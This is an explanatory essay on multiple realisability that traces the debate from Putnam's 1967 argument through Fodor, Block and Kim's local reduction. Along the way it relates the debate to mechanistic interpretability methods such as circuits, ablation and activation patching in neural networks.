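# Multiple realisability: whether a mental state or a model's behaviour has a single mechanism

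## Background: mental states, physical realisers and circuits in a network

Multiple realisability is the claim that one kind of mental state can arise from many different kinds of physical mechanism. Memory is a standard example. Humans remember using the hippocampus and bees using their mushroom bodies, which are very different brain structures. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds a hypothetical example, a silicon chip that would support memory without any neurons. If the claim is right, we can't define memory as a single kind of physical thing.

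Philosophers of mind have debated multiple realisability since 1967, when Hilary Putnam used it to argue against the theory that mental states are brain states. A similar question has since come up about artificial neural networks. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study how trained networks compute their outputs, and they often report "the mechanism" behind a behaviour, assuming that there is only one.

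### Types, tokens and the identity theory

A *type* is a kind of thing and a *token* is a particular occurrence of it. The string "1 1 2", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, contains two types of numeral and three tokens. Likewise, when two people believe that it will rain, there is one type of mental state and two tokens of it, one in each person.

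The sentence "mental states are physical states" can mean two things. On the weaker reading, each token of a mental state is a token of some physical state. On the stronger reading, each *type* of mental state is one type of physical state. Suppose two people both expect rain, but their brains encode the belief in quite different ways. This kind of multiple realisability is compatible with the weaker claim, since each belief is still a brain event, but it conflicts with the stronger claim, because the two beliefs don't share a single neural type.

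U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart developed the *mind-brain identity theory* in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, the theory is that experiences such as pain are brain processes and do not merely accompany them. Place compared this to lightning, which is an electric discharge even though "lightning" and "electric discharge" differ in meaning. People recognise lightning by looking at the sky, but it took theory and experiment to learn that it is an electric discharge. Identity theorists thought that science likewise had to discover the nature of pain.

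Philosophers usually illustrate the identity theory with the claim that pain is C-fibre firing, where C-fibres are a kind of nerve fibre. The neuroscience is crude, but the argument doesn't depend on it. An identity between types must hold without exception. If water is H2O, for example, nothing can be one without being the other. So if pain is C-fibre firing, a creature without C-fibres is never in pain, even when it is badly hurt and writhing. Putnam's objection starts from this consequence.

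### Roles and realisers

The main rival is *functionalism*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes as the doctrine that a state belongs to a mental type because of its role in the system, not its internal constitution. Tissue damage, for example, causes pain, which in turn causes the belief that one is in pain, a desire for relief, and behaviour such as crying out or nursing the injured part. For a functionalist, any internal state with those causes and effects is pain, whatever it is made of. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor pointed out in 1972 that ordinary functional kinds are already like this. A mousetrap is anything that does a mousetrap's job, whether it is made with wood, steel or glue.

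A *realiser* is the physical state or process that plays a mental state's role in a given case. If C-fibre firing plays the pain role in humans, it is the realiser of pain in humans. Some other state may be the realiser in an octopus.

Defining mental states by their causal roles is compatible with the identity theory. In 1966, David Lewis used such a definition to argue for the theory. He reasoned that an experience is defined by its causal role, that certain physical states occupy that role, and that those physical states are therefore the experiences. This argument identifies pain with one physical kind only if the same kind plays the role wherever there is pain, and identity theorists and their critics disagree about whether it does.

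*Multiple realisation* means that one kind of state actually has realisers of different physical kinds, and *multiple realisability* means that it could. Bees are a candidate for multiple realisation, while the silicon memory is so far a candidate only for multiple realisability. The realisers must also differ in a relevant way. No two brains match atom for atom, so if any difference were enough, every mental state would be multiply realised and the claim that a state is multiply realised would be trivial. *Grain* is how finely one divides states or mechanisms into kinds, and many disputes about whether two realisers "really" differ are disputes about grain.

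### How realisers can vary

The examples so far involve variation *across systems*. A human and a bee, or two people with different life histories, realise the same kind of state differently.

Realisers can also vary *over time* within one system because its structure changes. For example, after an injury destroys some of a patient's brain tissue, other tissue can come to support the lost ability over months of recovery. In 1993, Ronald Endicott assembled evidence of such physical changes in the brain from cases of trauma, damage, development and changing task demands.

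The most radical possibility is that a mental state's realiser varies while the brain's structure stays fixed. Terence Horgan raised this in the same year. He stressed that nobody knew, but suggested that mental states might be multiply realisable even in one person, given "the structure of his central nervous system at a single moment of his life". The same brain, wired as it is now, could realise a belief in one way on one occasion and in another way on the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups this remark with Endicott's evidence, under the heading of a single system over time, but Endicott's cases depend on a brain that has changed. Evidence of recovery after injury therefore does nothing to establish Horgan's suggestion.

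### Weights, activations and circuits

A neural network turns one set of numbers into another, using *weights*, the numerical strengths of its internal connections. Developers design a training process that adjusts the weights, rather than setting them by hand. In almost all cases, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), developers do not understand the mechanisms that result. After training, the weights normally stay fixed and are the same for every input, which makes a trained network a clear example of a fixed structure. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers the network computes between a particular input and its output, so they differ from input to input. Very roughly, weights correspond to the wiring of a brain and activations to its momentary firing.

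Most current language models are *transformers*, networks that consist of a stack of layers. At each position in a text the transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and every component reads from this stream and adds its own output to it. There are two main sorts of component. *Attention heads* move information between positions, for instance from a name early in a sentence to the place where the model has to produce the next word. *MLP blocks* (for "multi-layer perceptron") work on each position separately and transform what is there; retrieval of facts often happens in them. Leaving aside some rescaling, each layer performs a sum:

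stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress the importance of this additive form, which lets researchers split a computation into the contributions of single components. But these contributions are not independent, because the MLP block reads the stream after the attention heads have added to it, and later layers read what all earlier layers have added.

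A *mechanism* is a set of parts and causal steps organised to produce a behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) adopt a definition of this kind from the philosophy of science and argue that it fits what interpretability researchers are looking for. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, that researchers think produces a behaviour. In a well-known example, two attention heads work together to let a model pick up a pattern from the prompt. A circuit is a proposal about where in the network a mechanism lies, and leaves open what the mechanism computes at each step. To check a circuit, researchers commonly run it on its own over a set of prompts and compare the results with those of the full network. How closely the results match is the circuit's *faithfulness*.

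Researchers find out which components matter by interfering with them. In *ablation*, they overwrite a component's activations with zeros or an average and see what the model can no longer do. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations carry the information that the sentence is English, that it states a fact about a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and ablation may destroy all of this. *Patching* is more selective. In the procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark.

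A negative result is harder to interpret. If either of two components is enough to produce the right answer, ablating one leaves the answer unchanged, so a researcher who tests components one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Heimersheim and Nanda note that this happens in real models, where "backup" attention heads become active after a researcher ablates the head that normally performs the task. The compensation tends to be partial, so the ablation usually still has a visible effect.

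### One function, two formulas

The logical function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There is more than one way to compute it. The *exclusion formula*, "(A or B) and not (A and B)", checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. The *two-case formula*, "(A and not B) or (not A and B)", checks for A alone, checks for B alone, and accepts either. Here is every input, with the intermediate values that each formula produces:

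| A | B | A or B | not (A and B) | Exclusion formula: output | A and not B | not A and B | Two-case formula: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The two output columns are identical. These four rows cover every possible input, so testing a device from outside could not show which formula it uses. The intermediate columns differ, however. For the inputs 0,1 and 1,0, the exclusion formula gives the same intermediate values, 1 and 1, whereas the two-case formula's intermediate values swap.

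Patching would also reveal the difference. Suppose we run a two-case device on 0,1, save its value for "A and not B", which is 0, and insert that value while the device runs on 1,0. Both intermediate values are then 0, so the device wrongly outputs 0. In an exclusion device, the same experiment on either intermediate value replaces a 1 with a 1, so the output doesn't change.

Networks can show something close to multiple realisability. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two small networks, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain, whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities at the moment of response. Experiments that only set the input and read the output at that moment give no evidence about which network is which, however many one runs. With a recording from a single interior unit, about 17 trials are enough to reach expected odds of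 20 to 1 for the correct network.

He and colleagues also trained 30 networks to report the parity of a string of bits, which is XOR extended to longer inputs. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. In a patching test, the smallest group of units that carried the answer had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This is good evidence that the networks compute parity in different places, but weaker evidence that they use different algorithms. The counts also depend on a cut-off, because a group qualified only if patching it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

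### Several mechanisms, or several descriptions?

Now imagine some actual devices. An engineer builds one chip with gates for the exclusion formula and another with gates for the two-case formula. If we count mechanisms by their steps, XOR has different realisers in the two chips, and this is variation across systems. If she rewires a single chip from one formula to the other, it is variation over time. She could also put both sets of gates on one chip and add a switch that sends some inputs through one set and some through the other. Nothing in the structure of that chip ever changes, and yet it computes XOR in different ways on different occasions. (Someone may object that the switch and both sets of gates make up one larger mechanism. That is a dispute about grain.)

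All of these are facts about the chips, not about what an investigator knows or how they describe them. A chip can have a single mechanism even if an investigator cannot tell which one it is, or can describe it in more than one way. For example, each of the engineer's first two chips follows only one formula, but someone who sees only the outputs cannot tell which, because both formulas fit.

Inspecting a network's activations does not always show which formula it uses, because activations are numbers and a researcher has to decide which numbers count as "true". Consider a toy network with one hidden unit whose activation is 2A + B. On the inputs 0,0, 0,1, 1,0 and 1,1, the activation is 0, 1, 2 and 3. An output unit switches on only when the activation is between 0.5 and 2.5, so the network computes XOR. One researcher reads a value above 0.5 as "A or B" and a value below 2.5 as "not (A and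 B)", and reports the exclusion formula. Another reads a value near 2 as "A and not B" and a value near 1 as "not A and B", and reports the two-case formula. Both readings match the hidden unit on all four inputs, and they still match if someone patches in the unit's whole activation from another run. Yet the network has only one mechanism, which computes a weighted sum and checks whether it lies between 0.5 and 2.5.

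A stricter researcher could require each intermediate value to have its own unit, and would then reject both reports. So the number of descriptions that survive depends partly on the standard. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation *identifiable* when it is the only one that meets a fixed standard. They trained a small network on XOR and found a great many explanations that met the usual standards.

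## The case that one state can have many realisers

In his 1967 paper *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam asked whether pain is a brain state. Like Place with his example of lightning, he thought that analysing the word "pain" could not settle the question. He granted that the identity theorists' claim makes sense and might be true, but he argued that a rival hypothesis is more plausible.

### What the brain-state theorist has to find

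Putnam used "brain state" to mean a physical-chemical state of the brain. To identify pain with such a state, a theorist has to specify one that an organism is in if and only if it is in pain. The state has to be possible for the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses (Putnam had no doubt that octopuses feel pain), but not for any physically possible creature that cannot feel pain. If creatures on other planets feel pain, the laws of nature must guarantee that they have this state too.

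Putnam accepted that evolution might have produced the same physical state wherever there is pain. Octopuses and mammals have eyes with almost the same structure, although these evolved separately and from different kinds of cell. But he called the hypothesis about pain ambitious, and the identity theory claims more, because it is supposed to hold for every psychological state. One counterexample would refute it, and Putnam suggested hunger. If a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry, but the physical-chemical state that goes with hunger is different in each, the theory is false. He thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that we can find such a case, but he gave no physiology of hunger for either animal, and critics have since doubted whether the octopus is a good example.

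In *What Psychological States are Not*, Block and Fodor (1972) cited as further evidence Karl Lashley's doctrine of *equipotentiality*, on which many different brain structures can serve the same psychological function. They admitted that its generality is open to dispute, but pointed out that right-handed people who suffer an early brain injury can develop language in the right hemisphere. They also appealed to convergent evolution. Unrelated species that face the same environmental problem often come to look or behave alike despite their different physiology, and their psychology may converge in the same way. Finally, they argued that whatever physical state accompanies a mental state in some organism, it is probably possible to build a machine that resembles the organism psychologically but lacks that physical state.

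These considerations are not equally strong. The language case is an actual finding, but it involves a brain changed by injury, and it leaves open whether the right hemisphere handles language in a different way or in the same way in a different place. The appeal to convergence is an analogy between bodies and minds, and the machine case was a prediction about something nobody had built.

### The argument in steps

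In numbered form, the argument against the identity theory is short:

1. At least one mental kind is multiply realisable: it could have realisers of different physical kinds.
2. If a mental kind could have realisers of different physical kinds, it is not identical to any one of those kinds.
3. Therefore, at least one mental kind is not identical to any one of the physical kinds that can realise it.

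The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Suppose that premise 1 is true, and call the mental kind in question M. Premise 2 is about every mental kind, so it applies to M, and it follows that M is not identical to any one of its realising kinds.

Premise 2 holds because an identity between types allows no exceptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* applies this to two imaginary people. Alexander's pains go with C-fibre firing. Madeleine's go with the firing of some other type of fibre, called q-fibres. If pain were C-fibre firing, Madeleine could not be in pain without it, and if pain were q-fibre firing, Alexander could not be in pain without that. So pain is neither. (Strictly, we also have to assume that Madeleine's q-fibres can do the job on their own, with no C-fibres firing alongside them.)

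Madeleine only has to be possible, because if two things are identical, neither could exist without the other. Often the only evidence that such a creature is possible is that we can imagine one, and imagination is an unreliable guide. People could once imagine a solid sphere of uranium weighing more than 1,000 kilograms, which the laws of physics rule out. Defenders of the argument can reply that they need possibility only in the widest sense, which isn't limited by the laws of physics. Putnam's own case doesn't depend on this kind of possibility, because he offered it as an empirical hypothesis about the creatures that the laws of nature allow.

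As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Putnam argued only that pain probably doesn't correlate with a single physical-chemical state. He didn't put this argument in terms of realisers. The notion of realisation came in with functionalism, the theory he proposed in place of the mind-brain identity theory.

### Pain as a state of the whole organism

Putnam's alternative was that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He explained this with the idea of a *probabilistic automaton*, a system with a set of internal states and a table of rules. For each combination of internal state and sensory input, the table gives the probability of each next state and each output. It does not specify what the states are made of. If a system has states that are related in the way some table lays down, Putnam calls the true statement that it does a *Description* of the system. His hypothesis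 has four clauses:

1. Every organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton.
2. Every such organism has at least one Description of a certain kind, which means that it has the right sort of functional organisation.
3. No such organism divides into parts that each have a Description of that kind.
4. For every Description of that kind, there is a set of sensory inputs such that the organism is in pain exactly when it receives some input from the set.

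The first clause is empty, as Putnam admitted, since everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. The third prevents a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain. The second and fourth contain the substance of the theory, but he left them vague. He suggested that the organism would need something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sense organs that normally signal damage to the body. Painful inputs would be those to which it assigns a high negative value.

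His main reason for preferring this hypothesis was how we classify animals. We wouldn't call an animal thirsty unless it tended to seek out drink and then lost interest once it had drunk enough. So all the animals we call thirsty share a rough functional organisation, whereas their similar behaviour is much weaker evidence that they are physically alike. This is a fair point, but it also means that some of the similarity comes from how we sort animals and is not a discovery about them.

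A functional state is more than a pattern of behaviour. Putnam imagined two animals whose motor nerves are all cut, so neither can do anything. If one has working pain fibres and the other does not, only the first feels pain. But knowing an organism's functional state doesn't tell us its physical state. Putnam even allowed that, if souls exist, a body and soul together could be a probabilistic automaton.

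### Fodor's bridge laws

Putnam's target was the identity theory. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, attacked a broader doctrine, that every science must eventually reduce to physics. By the special sciences he meant all the others, such as psychology and economics. Suppose that psychology contains a law to the effect that anything in state S1 goes on to be in state S2:

S1 → S2

On the account of reduction that Fodor criticised, physics has to contain a corresponding law, and there must be two *bridge laws* to connect the vocabularies of the two sciences:

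P1 → P2 (the physical law)

S1 ↔ P1 and S2 ↔ P2 (the bridge laws)

The double arrow means that whatever is in either state is also in the other. We can then derive the psychological law by going from S1 to P1, from P1 to P2, and from P2 to S2.

Fodor illustrated the difficulty with money. Gresham's law, roughly that bad money drives out good, is about monetary exchanges, which people have made with wampum (shell beads), dollar bills and signed cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but it is hard to see what physical description, other than a very long list, could fit all of them and nothing else. A bridge law has to cover possible cases too, so the list would have to include every form of money there could ever be. If monetary exchange matched a single physical kind, Fodor wrote, this would be "an accident on a cosmic scale". He expected psychology to be in the same position, partly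 because a machine might one day fit our psychological descriptions without having any neurons.

The most that we can hope for, then, is a bridge statement with a list on one side:

S1 ↔ P1 or P2 or … or Pn

### The trouble with the disjunction

An identity theorist can reply that pain is C-fibre firing or q-fibre firing or whatever else realises it. A list of alternatives joined by "or" is called a *disjunction*. The numbered argument doesn't rule out this reply, because it denies only that pain is identical to any *one* item on the list. Putnam dismissed the reply as ad hoc in a single sentence.

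Fodor took it more seriously. He accepted that a disjunctive bridge statement may be true, but denied that it is a law, because the disjunction is not a scientific kind. For Fodor, the kinds of a science are those that appear in its laws, and joining two kinds with "or" doesn't always produce another kind. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and it is a law that friction causes heat. It is also true that if there is either sunlight on green plants or friction, there will be either carbohydrates or heat. But nobody would call this a further law of nature, or think that scientists ought to study "sunlight on green plants or friction" as a kind.

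Fodor's argument depends on defining kinds in terms of laws, and he conceded that people who disagree about what is a kind will probably also disagree about what is a law. The reductionist also needs a physical description of what the realisers of pain have in common. One might object that, unlike sunlight and friction, they all play the same role, but that is a psychological description.

Block and Fodor also saw no reason to believe that a disjunction that matched a mental state in every case would do so as a matter of law, and an accidental match would be of little philosophical interest. They argued that the same physical state can realise different mental states at different times. Suppose a pattern of firing realises anger on Monday and fear on Tuesday. It would then be on the lists for both anger and fear, so a creature with this pattern would always be both angry and afraid.

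This last objection is weaker than it looks. Philosophers distinguish between a *core realiser*, such as the pattern of firing itself, and a *total realiser*, which also includes the surrounding states that give the pattern its role. Those surrounding states must differ between Monday and Tuesday, because the pattern played a different role on each day. A list of total realisers therefore seems to avoid the problem, but it would be even longer and more miscellaneous, and the complaint that it isn't lawlike would remain.

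### Are one-way laws enough?

Robert Richardson objected in 1979 that Fodor had set too strict a requirement for reduction. The account Fodor criticised goes back to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who thought of reducing a theory as deducing its laws from those of another. According to Richardson, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Nagel needed only one-way bridge statements, which give a physical condition that is *sufficient* for the mental state. An example is "If C-fibres are firing, there is pain." Multiple realisability is compatible with such statements, because many different physical conditions can each be sufficient for the same mental state.

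Even if Richardson is right about Nagel, this doesn't help the identity theory, which needs the connection between pain and C-fibre firing to hold in both directions.

We also probably can't derive the laws of psychology in full from one-way statements. Suppose we know that P1 is sufficient for S1, that P1 leads to P2, and that P2 is sufficient for S2. We can then deduce that anything in P1 is in S1 and goes on to be in S2, but not that *everything* in S1 goes on to be in S2, because some things may be in S1 through a different realiser. To deduce that, we would have to add a statement covering every way of being in S1, which would be the long disjunction again.

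Besides, there may be more to reduction than deduction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Wiedemann–Franz law, which connects how well a metal conducts heat with how well it conducts electricity. Physicists can use it to deduce laws about one from laws about the other, but nobody thinks it reduces either theory to the other. Newton's laws, by contrast, explain Kepler's laws of planetary motion because planets are massive bodies. If reduction requires identities like this one, Richardson's one-way laws are not enough for reduction. Someone who uses "reduction" more loosely can still agree with him.

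### The emergency call

In 1984, Zenon Pylyshyn used an example to explain why psychologists should care whether psychological kinds match physical ones. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car accident, rushes to a phone and dials a 9 and then a 1. He will almost certainly dial another 1. We can predict this because we know that he has seen an emergency and wants help, and that the emergency number is 911.

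The same prediction works for an enormous variety of people. They may have learned the number and found out about the accident in different ways, and their brains and muscles may go through different sequences of events as they dial. A physiological explanation of one call connects one way of learning the number with one way of noticing the accident and one sequence of movements. If scientists had only explanations of this kind, they would miss the generalisation that covers all the callers.

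Pylyshyn later made the same point in *What is Cognitive Science?* using a poster that offers people money to take part in an experiment. Readers turn up because of what the poster means. An unlimited number of other sentences would have had the same effect, and they share no physical property that distinguishes them from sentences that would not.

We lose a generalisation at the physiological level in these examples, but they don't show that any particular call is beyond physiological explanation. Someone who knew enough about this pedestrian's nervous system could presumably predict where his finger would go next and explain how it got there.

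### Putnam against functionalism

By 1988 Putnam had turned the argument against his own theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now held that mental kinds are "computationally plastic" as well as "compositionally plastic". On this view, two systems can share a mental state even if they are in different computational states, just as they can if they are made of different things. The numbered argument remains valid if "computational" replaces "physical" throughout.

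Pylyshyn asks why a certain calculator is especially fast at finding the logarithm of 1. The answer depends on the calculator's method, and in particular on whether it stores some answers in advance. Two calculators could always give the same logarithms, one by working them out and the other by looking them up. Finding a logarithm therefore cannot be identical to either procedure, since each calculator does it without using the other's. If two people can likewise share a belief while their brains carry out different computations, then having the belief is not identical to being in either computational state.

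Block and Fodor had run into a similar problem in 1972. They considered a strict form of functionalism, on which each mental state is one state in an automaton's table. Such a state is defined by its outputs and by the states that follow it. So if one person's most likely response to a stubbed toe is to say "damn" and another's is to say "darn", they are in different states and, on this theory, have different types of pain. States that lead to different states are also different from each other. So if every state can eventually lead to every other, two automata that don't have all their states in common have none in common.

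Putnam's 1967 version was less strict than this, because it identified pain with receiving inputs that play a certain role, not with a single entry in the table. Block and Fodor noted that most of their objections leave room for a broader functionalism, which defines mental states by their relations to inputs, outputs and one another, without matching them one to one with the states of an automaton. How far computational plasticity damages functionalism therefore depends on how detailed its descriptions of mental states are. Plasticity is evidence against identifying a belief with one particular program, but a description of the belief's role that is general enough to fit several programs may still be correct.

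### What this means for a particular creature

The numbered argument concludes that a mental kind is not identical to any one of the physical kinds that can realise it. If Fodor is right about disjunctions, it isn't identical to the disjunction of all of them either. This is compatible with each particular creature having a definite mechanism. Putnam's octopus is a counterexample only if one physical state goes with hunger in the octopus and a different one goes with it in the mammal, and the argument would be just as good if physiologists knew both states in complete detail. The argument also leaves room for identities that hold only within one kind of structure, such as the human nervous system, and Jaegwon Kim later built his reply on this.

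Fodor thought that the main point of reduction is to explain the physical mechanisms by which events conform to the laws of a special science, and that this can be done even when the mechanisms vary from case to case and no physical kind matches the psychological one. He expected such explanations to account for the exceptions to psychological laws as well. A law that S1 leads to S2 fails when one of the physical states that realise S1 doesn't lead to any realiser of S2, and a lower-level science can explain why.

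Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, separates two claims that often go together under the name of reductionism. The first is that physics can explain every single occurrence that a special science can explain, and the second is that physics can explain every law of the special sciences. Many philosophers have supposed that multiple realisability refutes both, but Sober disputes this. The first claim, at least, looks safe, because we can explain why a particular octopus pulled back its arm without finding a state that it shares with every other creature that has been in pain.

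The same holds for the 30 networks that He and colleagues trained to compute parity. If those networks do use different algorithms, then computing parity is not the same as running any one of those algorithms. Each network might still use exactly one algorithm, which a researcher could find. We would need evidence about a particular network to tell whether it could use several.

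## Kim's reply, and realisers that change within one system

In a 1969 review of the book in which Putnam's paper first appeared, David Lewis pointed out that Putnam's argument allows a mental state to be identical to a different physical state in each kind of creature. Jaegwon Kim later built a general account of psychology and physical science around this idea. The account is simplest if a creature's realisers stay the same throughout its life, but they may change.

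### One winning number per week

Lewis compared the realisers of pain to the winning numbers in a lottery. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his example, these three statements seem to contradict each other:

1. There is only one winning number.
2. The winning number is 03.
3. The winning number is 61.

The contradiction disappears once we add that there is one winning number *per week*, and that 03 won this week and 61 last week. Similarly, an identity theorist can say that pain has one realiser *per kind of nervous system*. C-fibre firing might realise pain in humans while something else realises it in molluscs.

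Temperature is a precedent from physics. In a gas, it is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. The molecules of a solid can only vibrate in place, so physicists identify its temperature with a somewhat different quantity. A plasma has no intact molecules, and even a vacuum can have a temperature because of the radiation in it. Yet nobody concludes that the temperature of a gas is something more than the motion of its molecules.

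Kim had the same idea in 1972. Endicott (1993), in *Species-Specific Properties and More Narrow Reductive Strategies*, quotes him as saying that if humans are in pain exactly when they are in brain state A, and dogs exactly when they are in brain state B, we may identify human pain with A and canine pain with B.

This shows that multiple realisability is consistent with restricted identities, but not that any such identities exist. The rules of a lottery guarantee one winning number per week, but we have no similar guarantee that a mental state has one realiser per kind of nervous system.

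### Jade and pain

Fodor had argued that a long disjunction of physical states is not a scientific kind, and he took this to protect psychology from reduction to physics. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted the point about disjunctions but used it against psychology. He argued that if the disjunction of pain's realisers is not a scientific kind, then pain is not one either.

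Kim's example was jade. People once took jade for a single mineral, but it is two, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures. "Jade is green" looks like a law, and it even covers hypothetical cases, since it implies that if this pebble were jade, it would be green. But it is two laws joined together, one for each mineral. If all the millions of green samples in our records turned out to be jadeite, we would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about nephrite.

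What the statement lacks is *projectibility*. A generalisation is projectible if observing some instances of it gives us reason to expect the same of the next one. Kim argued that generalisations about unlike things joined by "or" can't be projectible, because otherwise we could confirm almost anything. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, explains the argument with a medical example:

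1. Suppose we have records of 50,000 people with arthritis, and ibuprofen helped all of them.
2. Everyone with arthritis also has "arthritis or lupus". So if this disjunction were projectible, the same records would confirm that ibuprofen helps everyone who has arthritis or lupus.
3. That statement implies that ibuprofen helps everyone who has lupus.
4. We would therefore have evidence about lupus without having examined a single person who has it.

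Kim accepted the objection that any kind can be written as a disjunction. Every emerald is either an African emerald or a non-African emerald, and this does not weaken the generalisation "All emeralds are green". African and non-African emeralds are alike in the ways that matter to mineralogy, and the trouble arises only when the disjuncts differ in such ways.

Suppose psychologists have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans. Kim thought we should not expect the same of Martians who feel pain but have a completely different physiology. Functionalists themselves generally accept that psychological regularities hold because of the underlying physical ones. The regularity about anxiety holds in humans because of how human brains are wired, and Martian brains are wired differently. Fodor also cannot easily say that pain is a scientific kind but the disjunction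 of its realisers is not. The two always occur together as a matter of natural law, so whatever we learn about the instances of one we also learn about the instances of the other.

Block doubts that realisers are as different as this argument requires. He points out that the laws of nature restrict what can do a given job, which he calls the *Disney Principle*. In Disney films teacups think and talk, but a real thinker needs much more structure than a teacup. Evolution, learning and design all work within such limits, so creatures that evolved separately may end up alike in ways that matter to psychology.

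His best example is Roger Shepard's work on generalisation. An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus will also respond to similar ones, and its tendency to do so falls off roughly exponentially with their distance from the original in a psychological space. If one step away halves the tendency, two steps away quarter it. Shepard found this in pigeons judging colours and in people listening to Morse code. He also showed that a well-designed creature would have the same curve, given simple assumptions about its needs and environment. This gives us some reason to expect the curve in the next creature we study, whatever its brain is like.

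Other regularities are accidents of a particular physiology. In the Second World War, pilots in unpressurised planes felt pains that dentists traced to dental work done without local anaesthetic. Block concedes that we shouldn't expect such pains in a creature whose pain has a different realiser. He concludes that being a kind is relative and a matter of degree: a mental state can be a good kind for predicting how a creature generalises and a poor one for predicting where it will feel phantom pains. This seems a fair but limited correction to Kim, because Block admits that we don't know how strict nature's limits are, and so "we don't know how right or how wrong" Kim is.

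### Causal powers

Kim also had a more direct argument, which can be set out in four steps:

1. Scientific kinds group things together by their causal powers.
2. When a physical state P realises a mental state M on some occasion, that instance of M has exactly the causal powers of P.
3. The different realisers of M have different causal powers.
4. Therefore M is not a scientific kind, because its instances don't have the causal powers in common that a kind requires.

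Kim called the second step the *Causal Inheritance Principle*. If it were false, he argued, a mental state would have powers that no physical fact could account for, and few physicalists would accept that. The principle applies to single instances of a mental state, so it doesn't imply that pain in general has the powers of some physical state. If pain is multiply realised, there is no single physical state whose powers it could share.

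The weak point in Kim's argument is the step to its conclusion. According to McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed* (1993), Kim is entitled to say that *some* way of classifying instances of M groups physically similar ones together and separates dissimilar ones. His conclusion requires that *every* classification by causal powers does this, which is false. Astronomers classify orbiting bodies by mass, position and movement, and ignore what the bodies are made of. Two planets can belong to one kind for this purpose even though their full sets of causal powers differ enormously.

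Kim's first premise requires only that things of one kind have *similar* causal powers, so realisers that differ in many of their effects could still share the ones that psychologists care about. McClamrock accepts Kim's point about jade, since perhaps no science has any use for a kind that contains just jadeite and nephrite. But he notes that Kim gives hardly any attention to successful sciences such as genetics, whose kinds often have physically different instances.

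### Local reduction

Kim's positive proposal doesn't depend on either of these arguments. Even if pain in general is a perfectly good scientific kind, there may still be physical laws about pain in each kind of creature. They would have this form:

If x has structure S, then x is in M if and only if x is in P.

Here M is a mental state and P is a physical one. For humans, S might be the human nervous system, M pain and P C-fibre firing. For octopuses, S and P would differ. This is Fodor's bridge law with a condition in front of it, and the condition removes Putnam's counterexample. An octopus that is hungry without being in the human hunger state doesn't have the human structure, so the law for humans doesn't apply to it.

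Laws like this allow what Kim calls *local reduction*. If we have such a law for each mental state, we can derive psychological laws from the physical laws of human brains, as in the account that Fodor criticised, but only for humans. Psychological laws for reptiles would be derived separately, using different physical states. These laws let us derive a psychological law in full for one kind of creature, unlike the one-way statements that Richardson thought sufficient.

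Kim defended the "if and only if" by imagining an engineer who wants to build a system with a certain psychology. She has to control both when each mental state occurs and when it doesn't. Knowing that P produces pain is no use to her if the system can also be in pain without P.

On this view there is a science of human pain and perhaps a science of reptilian pain, but a general science of pain would be no more than the two added together. Kim wrote that psychology "remains scientific, though perhaps not a science". He said we can either accept disjunctive kinds and count pain in general as one of them, or say that we have a *concept* of pain but that no single property answers to it. The second option still allows that people are in pain, just as tables exist even though there are no scientific laws about tables as such. Kim found the choice between these options troubling and said he had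 no interest in promoting either.

Block had earlier asked what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them all pains. Kim replied that they play the same role, and that a functionalist can't ask for anything more. Endicott objects that Kim's laws reduce human psychology, canine psychology and so on, but not general psychology, which these narrower theories would replace. Kim more or less accepts this, and it doesn't undermine the claim that each kind of creature has its own mechanism, though it would be more serious if the narrower theories also had to be given up.

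### When one person's brain changes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Block with arguing in 1978 that if a mental state's realisers vary within a single system, psychologists would have to divide mental states so finely that they would lose most of their generalisations. It adds that Endicott supplied the evidence from neuroscience. But Endicott describes Block's complaint as being about generalisations that hold across species, and presents his own argument about human brains as new. Block did discuss variation within individual people in 1996.

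Kim had considered this problem. His 1992 paper allows that the neural basis of pain might change "even in a single organism over time", so he attached his laws to the structure an organism has at a given time. If an injury changes someone's brain enough, her structure changes and a different law applies to her afterwards. In 1989 he had already written that species might be too broad a category, because people differ in where their brains carry out psychological functions.
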